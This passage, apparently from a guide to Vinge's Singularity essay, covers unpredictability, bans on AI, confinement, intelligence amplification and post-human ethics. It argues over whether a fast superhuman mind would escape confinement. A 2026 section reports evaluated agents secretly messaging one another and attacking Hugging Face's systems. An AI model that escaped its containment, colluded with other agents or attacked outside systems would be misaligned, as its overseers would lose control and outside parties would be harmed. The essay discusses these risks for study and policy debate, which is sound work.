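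Forecasters also have to say what they expect to grow explosively. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" for all cases in which AI systems help to build better ones. It separates cases where the level of intelligence explodes from cases where progress only becomes some multiple faster or the gains soon taper off. Chalmers adds that people care about an explosion because of particular abilities, such as doing science or bringing about peace, and that each of these will grow only if it is correlated with the ability that improves itself. He finds this more plausible for science than for the capacity to be happy.

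Speed is dangerous even without any new kind of thought. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would have twelve days to plan for every second its overseers spent deciding, and it would do 114 years of thinking in an hour. People could not read the record of that hour, so they would need other fast minds to check it. Burn-out would offer little protection, since the mind could do thousands of years of thinking first.

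A weakly superhuman mind is superhuman only in speed, so operators who controlled its clock could make it an ordinary mind by slowing it to the human rate. A strongly superhuman mind would keep its advantage at any speed, and it might reason in steps that its overseers could not follow.

Bostrom gives a reason not to rely on keeping AI systems in the weaker category. In the guide's summary, his three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, the set of tasks each does well, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A laboratory that built only fast copies of ordinary people would therefore still have to consider what those copies might build.

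## Does the Singularity make the future unknowable?

Vinge expected better minds, much more than faster ones, to create a world that people could not foresee. In the strong form of his claim, nobody living before the Singularity can know anything about the world after it. In the mild form, people will find later progress harder to understand than any earlier progress, and the difference will be one of kind.

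The 1993 essay supports both forms. Vinge's definition, in which "a new reality rules", points to the strong form, as does his statement that science fiction writers' most diligent extrapolations now led to "the unknowable". In a remark that the physicist Michael Nielsen later quoted, Vinge said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in the essay he also makes predictions about the world beyond that point. He writes that developments people had expected to take a million years would probably happen in the next century, and he describes how superhuman minds might communicate, merge and divide. He could not have written these passages if he had held the strong form literally.

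For the 1998 debate, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did. They objected most often to the claim that the Singularity makes the future unknowable. Vinge noticed that most people he talked to had a different objection, doubting that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that a single author sometimes did too. He separated three claims:

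- Verticality: at some point technology will develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people will create minds superior to their own.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which people cannot predict what will happen.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress exploded, but people had predicted the results fairly well, then either no Singularity had occurred, or one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it settled so that the participants would not misunderstand one another.

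Bostrom had objected to a definition based on prediction a year earlier, on the Extropians' email list. Dan Clemmensen, another member, had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, and credited the definition to Vinge. Bostrom replied that such a singularity depends on the observer. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, it would not occur for him, however violent the change. He proposed calling it "the horizon", partly because people might then be less inclined to use it as an excuse to stop thinking. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had given a similar warning in an after-dinner speech at an Extropian conference.

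Bostrom argued in his 1998 comment that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to make it turn out well. The strong claim could still be true, but nobody can consistently accept it and also give advice, as Vinge did when he told people to attend to the starting conditions.

The mild claim avoids this problem. *What is the Singularity?*, from the transhumanist policy group Transpolitica, argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions beyond present imagination without knowing what those will be. People who expect profound changes still have good reason to act beforehand, even if they cannot describe the changes.

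Bostrom also predicted that the new intelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that the first superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it. From this he derived the "track hypothesis", which holds that the future has a fairly small number of possible courses, each ending with matter arranged to satisfy one set of values as fully as possible. A forecaster could then ask which values the most influential people were likely to hold when someone built the first superintelligence.

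The track hypothesis depends on the assumption that the creators succeed. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only through "a serious mistake", but he did not estimate how likely such a mistake was. If one occurred, a forecaster could learn little from the creators' wishes. His prediction about space is more reliable because it depends less on values. He imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and it would have as much use for the matter of other stars as one that wanted to maximise pleasure.

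The prediction also conflicts with Vinge's suggestion, which Bostrom quoted, that alien civilisations seem absent because those that passed their own singularities are too strange for us to interact with. If they spread as Bostrom expected, astronomers might well have noticed. Vinge partly retreated from the suggestion in his reply to another commentator, the science fiction writer David Brin, writing that the tendency of intelligent species to destroy themselves would explain the silence better than the Singularity.

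Bostrom did accept that we could be ignorant of the future in two ways. Someone who knew that the universe would be arranged to maximise pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement does that, and would not know what the pleasure felt like. He wrote that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in the second way as we are to goldfish.

### Is a person like a goldfish?

Hanson thought Vinge's goldfish comparison was misleading because it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each is baffled by anything much higher up. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can because they acquired general language. He pointed to theories of language, logic and computation, which draw a sharp line between general systems and very restricted ones. He wrote that even some really stupid computer programs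 can understand almost anything a person explains to them in enough detail.

On this view, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on whether it can reason abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Hanson added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. He also pointed out that Vinge had used present ideas about minds to discover how strange future minds might be. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

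Damien Sullivan reached a similar conclusion using a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In it, a square contains all truths, and a branching tree inside the square represents what people have learned. A superhuman mind might be born finding the whole tree as obvious as we find counting, and might grow new branches quickly. But those branches would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded person could follow them given enough time. Sullivan compared the gap between human and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with more. He saw no evidence of a difference in kind above the human level, like the difference between any computer and a wristwatch.

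These arguments work well against the claim that people could never understand a superhuman mind, but they bear less on whether people could foresee what it would do. In July 1998 a contributor to the Extropians' list who also expected superhuman minds to be understandable gave an example that shows why. He imagined using an 8086, an early personal computer chip, to break codes that a much later chip generates and changes every day. The old chip might break every code, but only after the code had gone out of use. Similarly, people who worked out a superhuman plan years after its completion would have understood it without having predicted it. Hanson's point about detailed explanations also requires someone who is able and willing to give them honestly.

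### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen, who worked on quantum theory, questioned the word "unknowable". He took it to mean "unpredictable", and he considered an event predictable to some degree if people can reasonably think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. The future would be wholly unpredictable in this sense only if people considered every possible outcome equally likely.

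Nielsen thought the laws of physics already rule out some outcomes. Special relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone will send a signal faster than light, because such signals could also travel back in time. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. He concluded that people can discover the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

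Mathematics sets limits too. Nielsen's example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to work out the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, from a compressed description. A small description can specify an enormous network. If each gate has a label 100 bits long, the network can have 2¹⁰⁰ gates, about 10³⁰. A machine that evaluated a billion billion gates per second would need roughly 40,000 years to go through them all. In the same time, a machine a million times faster could only handle labels about twenty bits longer.

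Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every case. Nielsen overstated the proof when he wrote that it also covers quantum computers. Most experts expect the problem to be hard for quantum computers too, but nobody has proved it.

Vinge accepted the general point. He recalled suggesting, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively check. He agreed that Nielsen had given clear examples of goals that would remain unattainable.

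Limits of this kind leave most of the interesting questions open. A superhuman mind that obeys relativity could still care for people or exterminate them. Nielsen acknowledged this, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

Another reason Vinge doubted that everything would change at once was that a superhuman machine might have no interest in the things people care about. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to dominate the Earth, because they mostly need different things from it. If machines likewise occupied a niche that people do not use, some parts of human life would remain as predictable or unpredictable as before. He found this plausible, and added that people might mistake such a machine for a force of nature.

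### What insects get right about people

Finney kept the comparison with lower animals and examined what it implies. Insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Its model represents a human only as a large animal that may be dangerous, which is accurate enough for the butterfly's purposes, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people successfully. Finney concluded that people might predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour at a human level of detail, while being unable to understand most of the posthumans' thinking.

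The analogy shows that useful predictions do not require deep understanding, but it offers limited reassurance. Insects' responses to people come from natural selection, which kept the ones that succeeded over a very large number of generations. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history to rely on. An instinct to avoid large animals also does not help insects avoid insecticide.

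### Vinge's reply

Vinge replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition against it rested partly on an analogy with distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, and he apologised for depending on such assumptions. He still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, and he thought the mild form remained very credible.

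Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" acted as a mental block, and that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to analyse life after the Singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not, but he said he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the transition was slow, engaging in it was "a matter of life and death". Hanson wrote soon afterwards that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word".

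Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, suggested that the Singularity is a horizon that will always lie ahead, because people who raise their own intelligence as they approach it will see further. In one of the September emails that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard it this way. He still preferred "singularity". To him, "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which people had coped with because human minds are flexible, and he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also implied that the person who crosses it is the same one who set out. Vinge compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child. The child contains the embryo but is hardly just an improved version of it.

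The embryo comparison is about identity more than knowledge. Lorrey could accept it and still say that somebody at every stage understands what is going on. But the comparison weakens his reassurance, because whoever understands may no longer be the person who wanted to know.

### What "singularity" came to mean

By 1998 so many people used the word in their own way that Hanson called it an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had distinguished three varieties, which Broderick reported in his comment for the debate:

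- The Transcension: people change themselves, or upload their minds, and become something completely different.
- The Inflexion Point: progress follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the place where it begins to slow down.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: the date after which people can no longer understand or predict much of what happens.

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it was so overwhelming. He had seen many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as some believers end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. The idea could also make people feel helpless.

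Yudkowsky's concept of the Singularity still included unknowability in 1998. He described it as an instance of Vinge's, with greater-than-human intelligence, changes in the basic rules and positive feedback. In 2007 he separated these ideas into three schools, in a post that also appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). According to Accelerating Change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, technology follows smooth curves that allow fairly exact forecasts. According to the Event Horizon, Vinge's school, the future becomes unpredictable once minds more intelligent than ours shape it. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's idea that intelligence improves itself.

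Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another but that the strong versions tend to conflict. If nothing after the Singularity is predictable, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curves past it or forecast, as the strong version of Good's idea does, that intelligence will keep improving itself until it meets physical limits.

LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, follows this classification and also puts Vinge under the Event Horizon. That fits his definition, and he told Broderick that the "wall" was part of what he wanted the word to convey. But the essay draws on most of the other ideas as well:

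| Meaning | Who named it | Role in the 1993 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fails | Sandberg's Wall, Yudkowsky's Event Horizon, Bostrom's Unpredictability | The definition of the Singularity |
| Minds superior to ours appear | Bostrom's Superintelligence | The cause |
| Intelligence improves itself | Yudkowsky's Intelligence Explosion | The reason for a fast transition |
| Technology follows a steady curve | Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change | The basis for the date |
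| People become something else | Sandberg's Transcension | One possible outcome |
| Progress slows down | Sandberg's Inflexion Point | What happens if there is no Singularity |

Vinge can consistently forecast the Singularity and call the future after it unknowable, as long as he uses the hardware curve only to date the arrival of superhuman minds. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, writes that people have used the term "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

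### How much people could still know

The best argument for the strong form, which Yudkowsky attributed to the Event Horizon school, is that predicting exactly what a more intelligent mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as it did.

This is true of the moves but not of the result. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner, because the spectator knows that it plays to win and how strong it is. Similarly, if people knew a superhuman mind's goals, they might predict roughly where it would take the world, though not the steps. If they did not know its goals, they would have little to go on beyond Nielsen's limits and a few general expectations, such as Bostrom's about space.

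So the strong form of the claim fails, and Vinge's explanation of his metaphor does not depend on it. He told Broderick that a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", which leaves room for a better model.

The mild form survives, but it is less dramatic, and Hanson thought it amounted to little more than the claim that superhuman minds would bring big changes. The contributor who wrote about the 8086 had remarked that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor could people in 1898 predict 1998. The mild form still goes beyond this ordinary ignorance. Nobody in 1898 could foresee the transistor, but the engineers who eventually built it understood it and could teach it to others. If Vinge was right, the inventors after the Singularity would not be human, and even the best human experts might follow their work only partly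 or too late.

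## Could the Singularity be stopped or steered?

People could decide to avoid the Singularity without foreseeing the world after it, but Vinge doubted that they could act on that decision. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, progress towards the Singularity would continue.

### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

In a few lines of the essay, Vinge argues that banning an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first. He recalls the laws in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but objects that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it. A country that forbids the advance gives up this advantage while others pursue it.

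Eric Drexler had made the same case at much greater length in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule with tiny machines. He considered several ways of stopping research on AI and nanotechnology, and expected all of them to fail:

- If some scientists refuse to do the work, others will do it.
- A local or national ban works only where people have the power to pass one, so its greatest success would be to let a more repressive state take the lead.
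- A worldwide ban by force would require one power to conquer others that have nuclear weapons, and then to restrain itself and watch everyone else forever.

Drexler found a worldwide treaty with inspections more promising, but still thought it almost impossible. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and fairly large facilities, so inspectors know what to look for. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each useful in itself, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. AI is also software, which a laboratory could hide. This point is weaker now than in 1986, because developers train the most capable systems in very large data centres, although the finished software is still easy to copy.

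The competition argument seems to conflict with another of Vinge's claims. He thought a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. If he was right, whoever built one first would gain no lasting advantage, and rivals who knew this would have no reason to race. They might still build one by accident, because the earlier steps do bring advantages and nobody can be sure which step is the last safe one.

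Vinge was less convincing about fear. Suppose two rival developers must each decide whether to continue or pause. Being first is worth 10 to a developer, and if both continue, each has an even chance of it. A disaster would cost each of them 100, and is equally likely whether one continues or both do. The average results for one developer are:

| Chance of disaster | What the rival does | Result of continuing | Result of pausing |
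|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Continues | −3 | −8 |
| 8% | Pauses | 2 | 0 |
| 12% | Continues | −7 | −12 |
| 12% | Pauses | −2 | 0 |

At 8%, a developer does better by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses, though both would be better off if both paused. This is the situation Vinge describes. At 12%, a developer still prefers to continue if its rival does, but prefers to pause if its rival pauses. An agreement to pause could then last if each side could check on the other.

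In this example, a strong enough fear removes the temptation to cheat, leaving only the problem of trust. That problem is serious, because a single developer who thinks the risk is small would continue, giving the others a reason to continue too. But Vinge's claim that even universal fear among governments would make no difference holds only if they could never verify each other's restraint, which Drexler argued but Vinge did not.

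### Confinement and rules

Drexler thought nobody could stop the research, so he wanted the democracies to lead it. Their lead had to be "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who feared losing the race might panic. He still thought opposition could help by bringing "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone particular dangers until people were ready for them.

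Many of his precautions concern assemblers, the molecular machines at the centre of the book, some of which could copy themselves. He proposed experimenting with them in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Each laboratory would let information out but no devices, and any attempt to open it would destroy its contents.

For AI, he relied more on design and institutions. A system could have many different parts, including some that reject proposed actions on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. People could also use intelligent machines to "check and balance one another", like the branches of a government. He concluded that people could make AI systems trustworthy, at least by human standards.

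In Vinge's summary, Drexler proposed placing superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and he rejected both the rules and the confinement.

Vinge thought physical confinement was "intrinsically impractical", and had little doubt that a prisoner thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually get free. Drexler had used the same millionfold figure to reassure his readers, arguing that machines that think so quickly "will have more time for second thoughts". Either conclusion is reasonable, depending on whether the machine shares its keepers' aims.

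Drexler's reasoning about assemblers supports Vinge here. He expected simple self-copying machines to be easy to contain because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He called protecting assemblers from theft "a different and greater problem", because the thieves would be intelligent. A superhuman mind that wanted to leave would be an intelligent opponent already inside the laboratory. Sealing the laboratory would also help little, since it would still let information out, and information is what people would want from such a mind.

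Vinge's argument against confinement is weaker if other machines help guard the prisoner. In his analogy the prisoner faces slow humans, whereas Drexler's machines would watch one another at their own speed. The essay does not discuss this arrangement, which would make escape harder but require people to trust the machines that stood guard.

The other part of the proposal was to build rules into the machine, like those that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He regretted this because he found Asimov's dream "a wonderful one". He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities, which could grant that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

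This is the competition argument again, applied to the design of machines, and it depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability. Customers have little use for an engineer, human or artificial, who ignores instructions, so some kinds of safety would help a product sell. Rules that greatly reduced ability would last only if all rivals had to follow them. Vinge did not estimate the reduction, and in 1993 nobody had a machine on which to measure it.

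### Small choices at the start

After arguing that people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, Vinge wrote, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He thought this gave people some freedom to set the initial conditions and make a less hostile outcome more likely. He compared the process to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can set off, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

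The avalanche comparison is only partly encouraging, because someone who sets off an avalanche can choose the time and the slope but can't control the snow once it is moving. If Vinge was right about the speed of the transition, people would have to make nearly all the useful choices beforehand, when they knew least about what they were starting.

### Intelligence amplification

The choice Vinge discussed in most detail was whether to reach superhuman intelligence by extending human abilities. He believed this was already happening, mostly unnoticed by the developers of the technology, because every improvement in finding and sharing information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

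Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. Engineers could build on these solutions without first working out what a mind is. He thought AI and IA research would often help each other, and he did not want AI funding cut. He wanted people to recognise that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as work on AI, and he listed projects that would become more important as a result.

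Vinge proposed letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments. He asked how much work had gone into helping people use chess programs to play better than the programs alone. He thought such contests could encourage research on intelligence amplification (IA), as admitting computers to tournaments had encouraged AI research. Such a team would beat its own computer only as long as the person noticed things the program missed.

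Vinge also proposed using local computer networks to make groups of people more effective than their individual members. He suggested treating the group as a "combination organism" and inventing something like rules of order for it. The software could keep the discussion on topic and separate members' expertise from their egos. He intended this for teams with a shared task, and warned that in politics it would only give more power to whoever wrote the rules.

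Vinge was most impressed by the Internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He thought that the computer systems of 1993 would "break under the weight of their own complexity" without the help their operators gave one another on Usenet. Nobody had designed this "group mind", and Vinge saw the network's anarchic growth as evidence of its potential, but growth that nobody directs is also hard to steer.

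Vinge had hoped that his survey of IA would reveal some clearly safer approaches. By the end of it, he was sure only that people should consider these projects and that they might provide more options. He gave three reasons for doubt:

- One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".
- Millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from nothing might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".
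- Even the more equal prospect of an Internet that woke up together with all of humanity could seem a nightmare, as it does in Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

The point about evolution is the most interesting, because it reverses the usual view that a human starting point is safer. It is also the least certain, and Vinge said only that a mind built from scratch "might possibly" be more benign. People know the faults of human nature and have laws and customs for dealing with many of them, but a mind built from scratch could have faults that nobody has seen before.

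It would also be hard to keep to the path of intelligence amplification (IA) after choosing it. If progress in IA helps AI, as Vinge believed, a society that favoured IA for safety would also bring independent machine minds closer. Amplified people would have rivals too, so competition would affect the choice of path.

### The competition argument in 2026

In 2026, AI developers slowed down in some places. In July, OpenAI was evaluating agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Confinement failed in this case, but that does not prove Vinge's claim that it is impractical in principle, since better barriers might have held.

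OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

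A simple reading of the competition argument would not predict OpenAI's pause, because the company gave up time while its rivals could carry on. But a developer can have selfish reasons to stop and repair a system that attacks other companies, because such a system is a liability to its maker. Vinge's argument was about permanent bans, and a temporary pause by one company does not show whether a ban could last.

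Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to match this. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals slow down too. The evaluators could still make an agreement easier to reach, because they could check whether a company was keeping it.

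Anthropic had already shown the effect of competitive pressure in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Drexler had likewise made caution depend on a comfortable lead. But if two companies followed this condition while level with each other, both would continue, however dangerous they thought the next system was.

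A government could remove the difficulty with rules that bind all its companies at once, but President Donald Trump refused to slow the industry. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", in remarks covered by the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) and CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

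That same week, the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks. The White House announced that the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which suggests that Beijing did not see the talks as a way to halt the technology.

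The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in November, before travelling to China for Trump's third meeting of the year with President Xi Jinping. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that the dialogue was to continue in Shenzhen and that Bessent said the countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

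These accounts do not contradict Vinge, because nothing in them limits what either country may build. Drexler thought verifying limits would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, as closely as if they were working together. He considered cooperation at least as easy to negotiate as arms control, because both sides would share a goal, and he cited the joint American and Soviet space mission of the 1970s as an example. He also wanted to offer the Soviet Union a role in the institutions managing the new technologies, since even a refused offer would reassure it somewhat.

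The incident channel is much weaker than inspection, because each government would be reporting its own accidents. It could still change what each believes about the danger and about the other's intentions. In the two-developer example, a pause can last only if both think the risk is high and each expects the other to stop.

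## Did Vinge see the end of the human era as a disaster or a fulfilment?

Vinge's essay describes both a dreadful future and a hopeful one after the Singularity, and he suspected that the two might be much the same world.

### Worse than extinction

Vinge asks how bad the post-human era could be and answers "pretty bad". The first possibility he lists is the physical extinction of the human race. He also cites Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rulers now depend on people to grow food, pay taxes and fight wars, and a ruler who could use machines instead would have less reason to look after them.

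Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and he asked readers to consider how people treat animals. Some of the cruder abuses seemed implausible to him in a post-human world, but there would still be work for minds of roughly human ability, inside autonomous devices or as small self-aware programs running the lower functions of a larger mind. Some might do nothing except process signals, and these would resemble whales more than people. Others might be very human-like but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. Even if none of them were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing to humans that remained.

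Vinge does not explain why this would be worse than extinction. One reason is that the dead cannot suffer, whereas a mind kept for one task might suffer for as long as the task lasted. Another is that its makers could choose what it wanted. Sheepdog breeders kept the wolf's urge to stalk and chase but weakened its urge to kill. The makers of a mind could alter a copied person far more precisely, removing homesickness or ambition wherever it got in the way. The resulting mind might be perfectly content, but many people would still find this horrible.

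The scenario assumes that human-like minds would be an efficient way to get the work done. That is most plausible soon after the Singularity, if copied people were the only all-purpose minds available. Once simpler programs could do the same jobs with less computing, nobody would have a practical reason to keep human traits in the software doing the work.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge's one suggestion about how stronger minds ought to treat weaker ones comes from Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge clearly remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, and he asked for help in his list of sources. People on the internet had pointed him to related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", which concerns how humans might deal with extraterrestrials,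 but not to the rule itself.

Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and admitted that most of his friends did not believe it. He wrote that the difficulty lies in stating its "game-theoretic payoff". Between equals, the ordinary Golden Rule can benefit those who follow it, because people who meet again can return a kindness or an injury. A mouse cannot return the kindness of a person who spares it, and a superhuman mind has no obvious reason to reward that person on the mouse's behalf. Those in the middle would like their superiors to follow the rule, but they gain nothing by following it towards their inferiors unless their superiors are watching and care about what they see.

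Vinge valued the rule for a different reason. If people managed to follow it, he thought, that might indicate how plausible such kindness is "in this universe". On this view, kindness to animals would be evidence that at least one powerful species can be kind without getting anything in return. The record so far is mixed. People protect endangered species and care for elderly pets, but they also raise billions of animals in cramped sheds. Even a good human record would reveal little about minds with a different origin. Vinge also thought the advice might come too late to matter.

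### Why the best case troubled him

Vinge then supposed that people could have everything they hoped for from the Singularity. Humans would become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly and might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, unlike in Stent's golden age, and people would be practically immortal.

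His trouble with this world begins with immortality. He thought an immortal mind would have to grow, because one that never grew would end up repeating itself like a tape loop. The most chilling picture of that fate he had seen was Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967). But when a growing mind has become great enough and looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

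If a mind doubled in size every thousand years and never lost a memory, the person who began the process would make up less than a thousandth of it after ten thousand years and about a millionth after twenty thousand. Vinge compared this with two theories in which new life grows gradually out of old life. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that living things started as an adjunct to a more primitive life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms was the great driving force of evolution. Vinge thought the same gradual growth of new life from old would have to occur within one immortal person.

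This is a reason for unease more than an objection. Adults mostly cannot remember being four, yet few regard outgrowing that self as a kind of death. Many feel tenderly towards the child they were, so growth need not destroy fellow-feeling, although a four-year-old and an adult differ much less than the two minds in Vinge's example. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge wrote that he did not object to becoming something much greater, only that the goal "is not quite what it might have seemed in the past". He also wrote that radical optimism leads to apocalyptic endpoints even if there is no hidden catch.

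### Good and evil

In Vinge's best case, immortality would unsettle the idea of a person, and so would the ability of strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. He wrote that the ego had been the bedrock of "hardheaded rationalism" for several centuries, and that AI and intelligence amplification were both undermining it. He concluded that the Singularity is disturbing less because humans leave centre stage than because it contradicts some of their deepest ideas about what it is to exist.

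From one angle, Vinge wrote, this future fits people's happiest dreams, "a place unending, where we can truly know one another". From another, it looks much like his worst case. In both, a mind becomes part of something larger, either as a person joining other minds or as a human-like component. To tell the two apart, one would want to know whether the person agreed to join and could leave, but both questions assume that a separate person still exists.

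For this reason Vinge thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". That frame, he argued, assumes isolated minds that never change and that communicate through narrow channels. Punishment, for example, assumes that the person in prison is the one who committed the crime, which becomes unclear if the criminal has since merged with ten other people. According to workshop notes that NASA printed, people at the symposium had noticed the same problem and asked whether murder would mean the same thing in a universe where everyone had a back-up copy.

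Vinge's claim is too broad if it covers everything that might happen. Unaltered people would remain separate minds, so the ordinary objections to killing or enslaving them would still fully apply. Pain would presumably still be bad in a mind that could change size. His claim applies better to minds that merge, where it is hard to say who has gained or lost.

Vinge expected some kind of ethics to survive. He saw the beginnings of one in I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, and perhaps in rules that distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them. Under rules of the second kind, a mind would treat closely linked minds as parts of itself and distant ones as others. People who communicated only by speech would count as others, so their safety would depend on a principle like the Meta-Golden Rule. The essay ends hopefully, with Freeman Dyson's description of God as "what mind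 becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

### Bacteria and corporations

Vinge returned to the comparison with animals in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, a short essay he wrote for the 1996 British national science fiction convention, which was later attached to his 1998 replies. He argued that the comparison was the wrong one. He observed that people fear the post-human era because they reason from how humans treat animals, and that "from that they have much to fear". He thought the fear rested on a picture of evolution in which one creature succeeds at another's expense, and he offered two alternatives to it.

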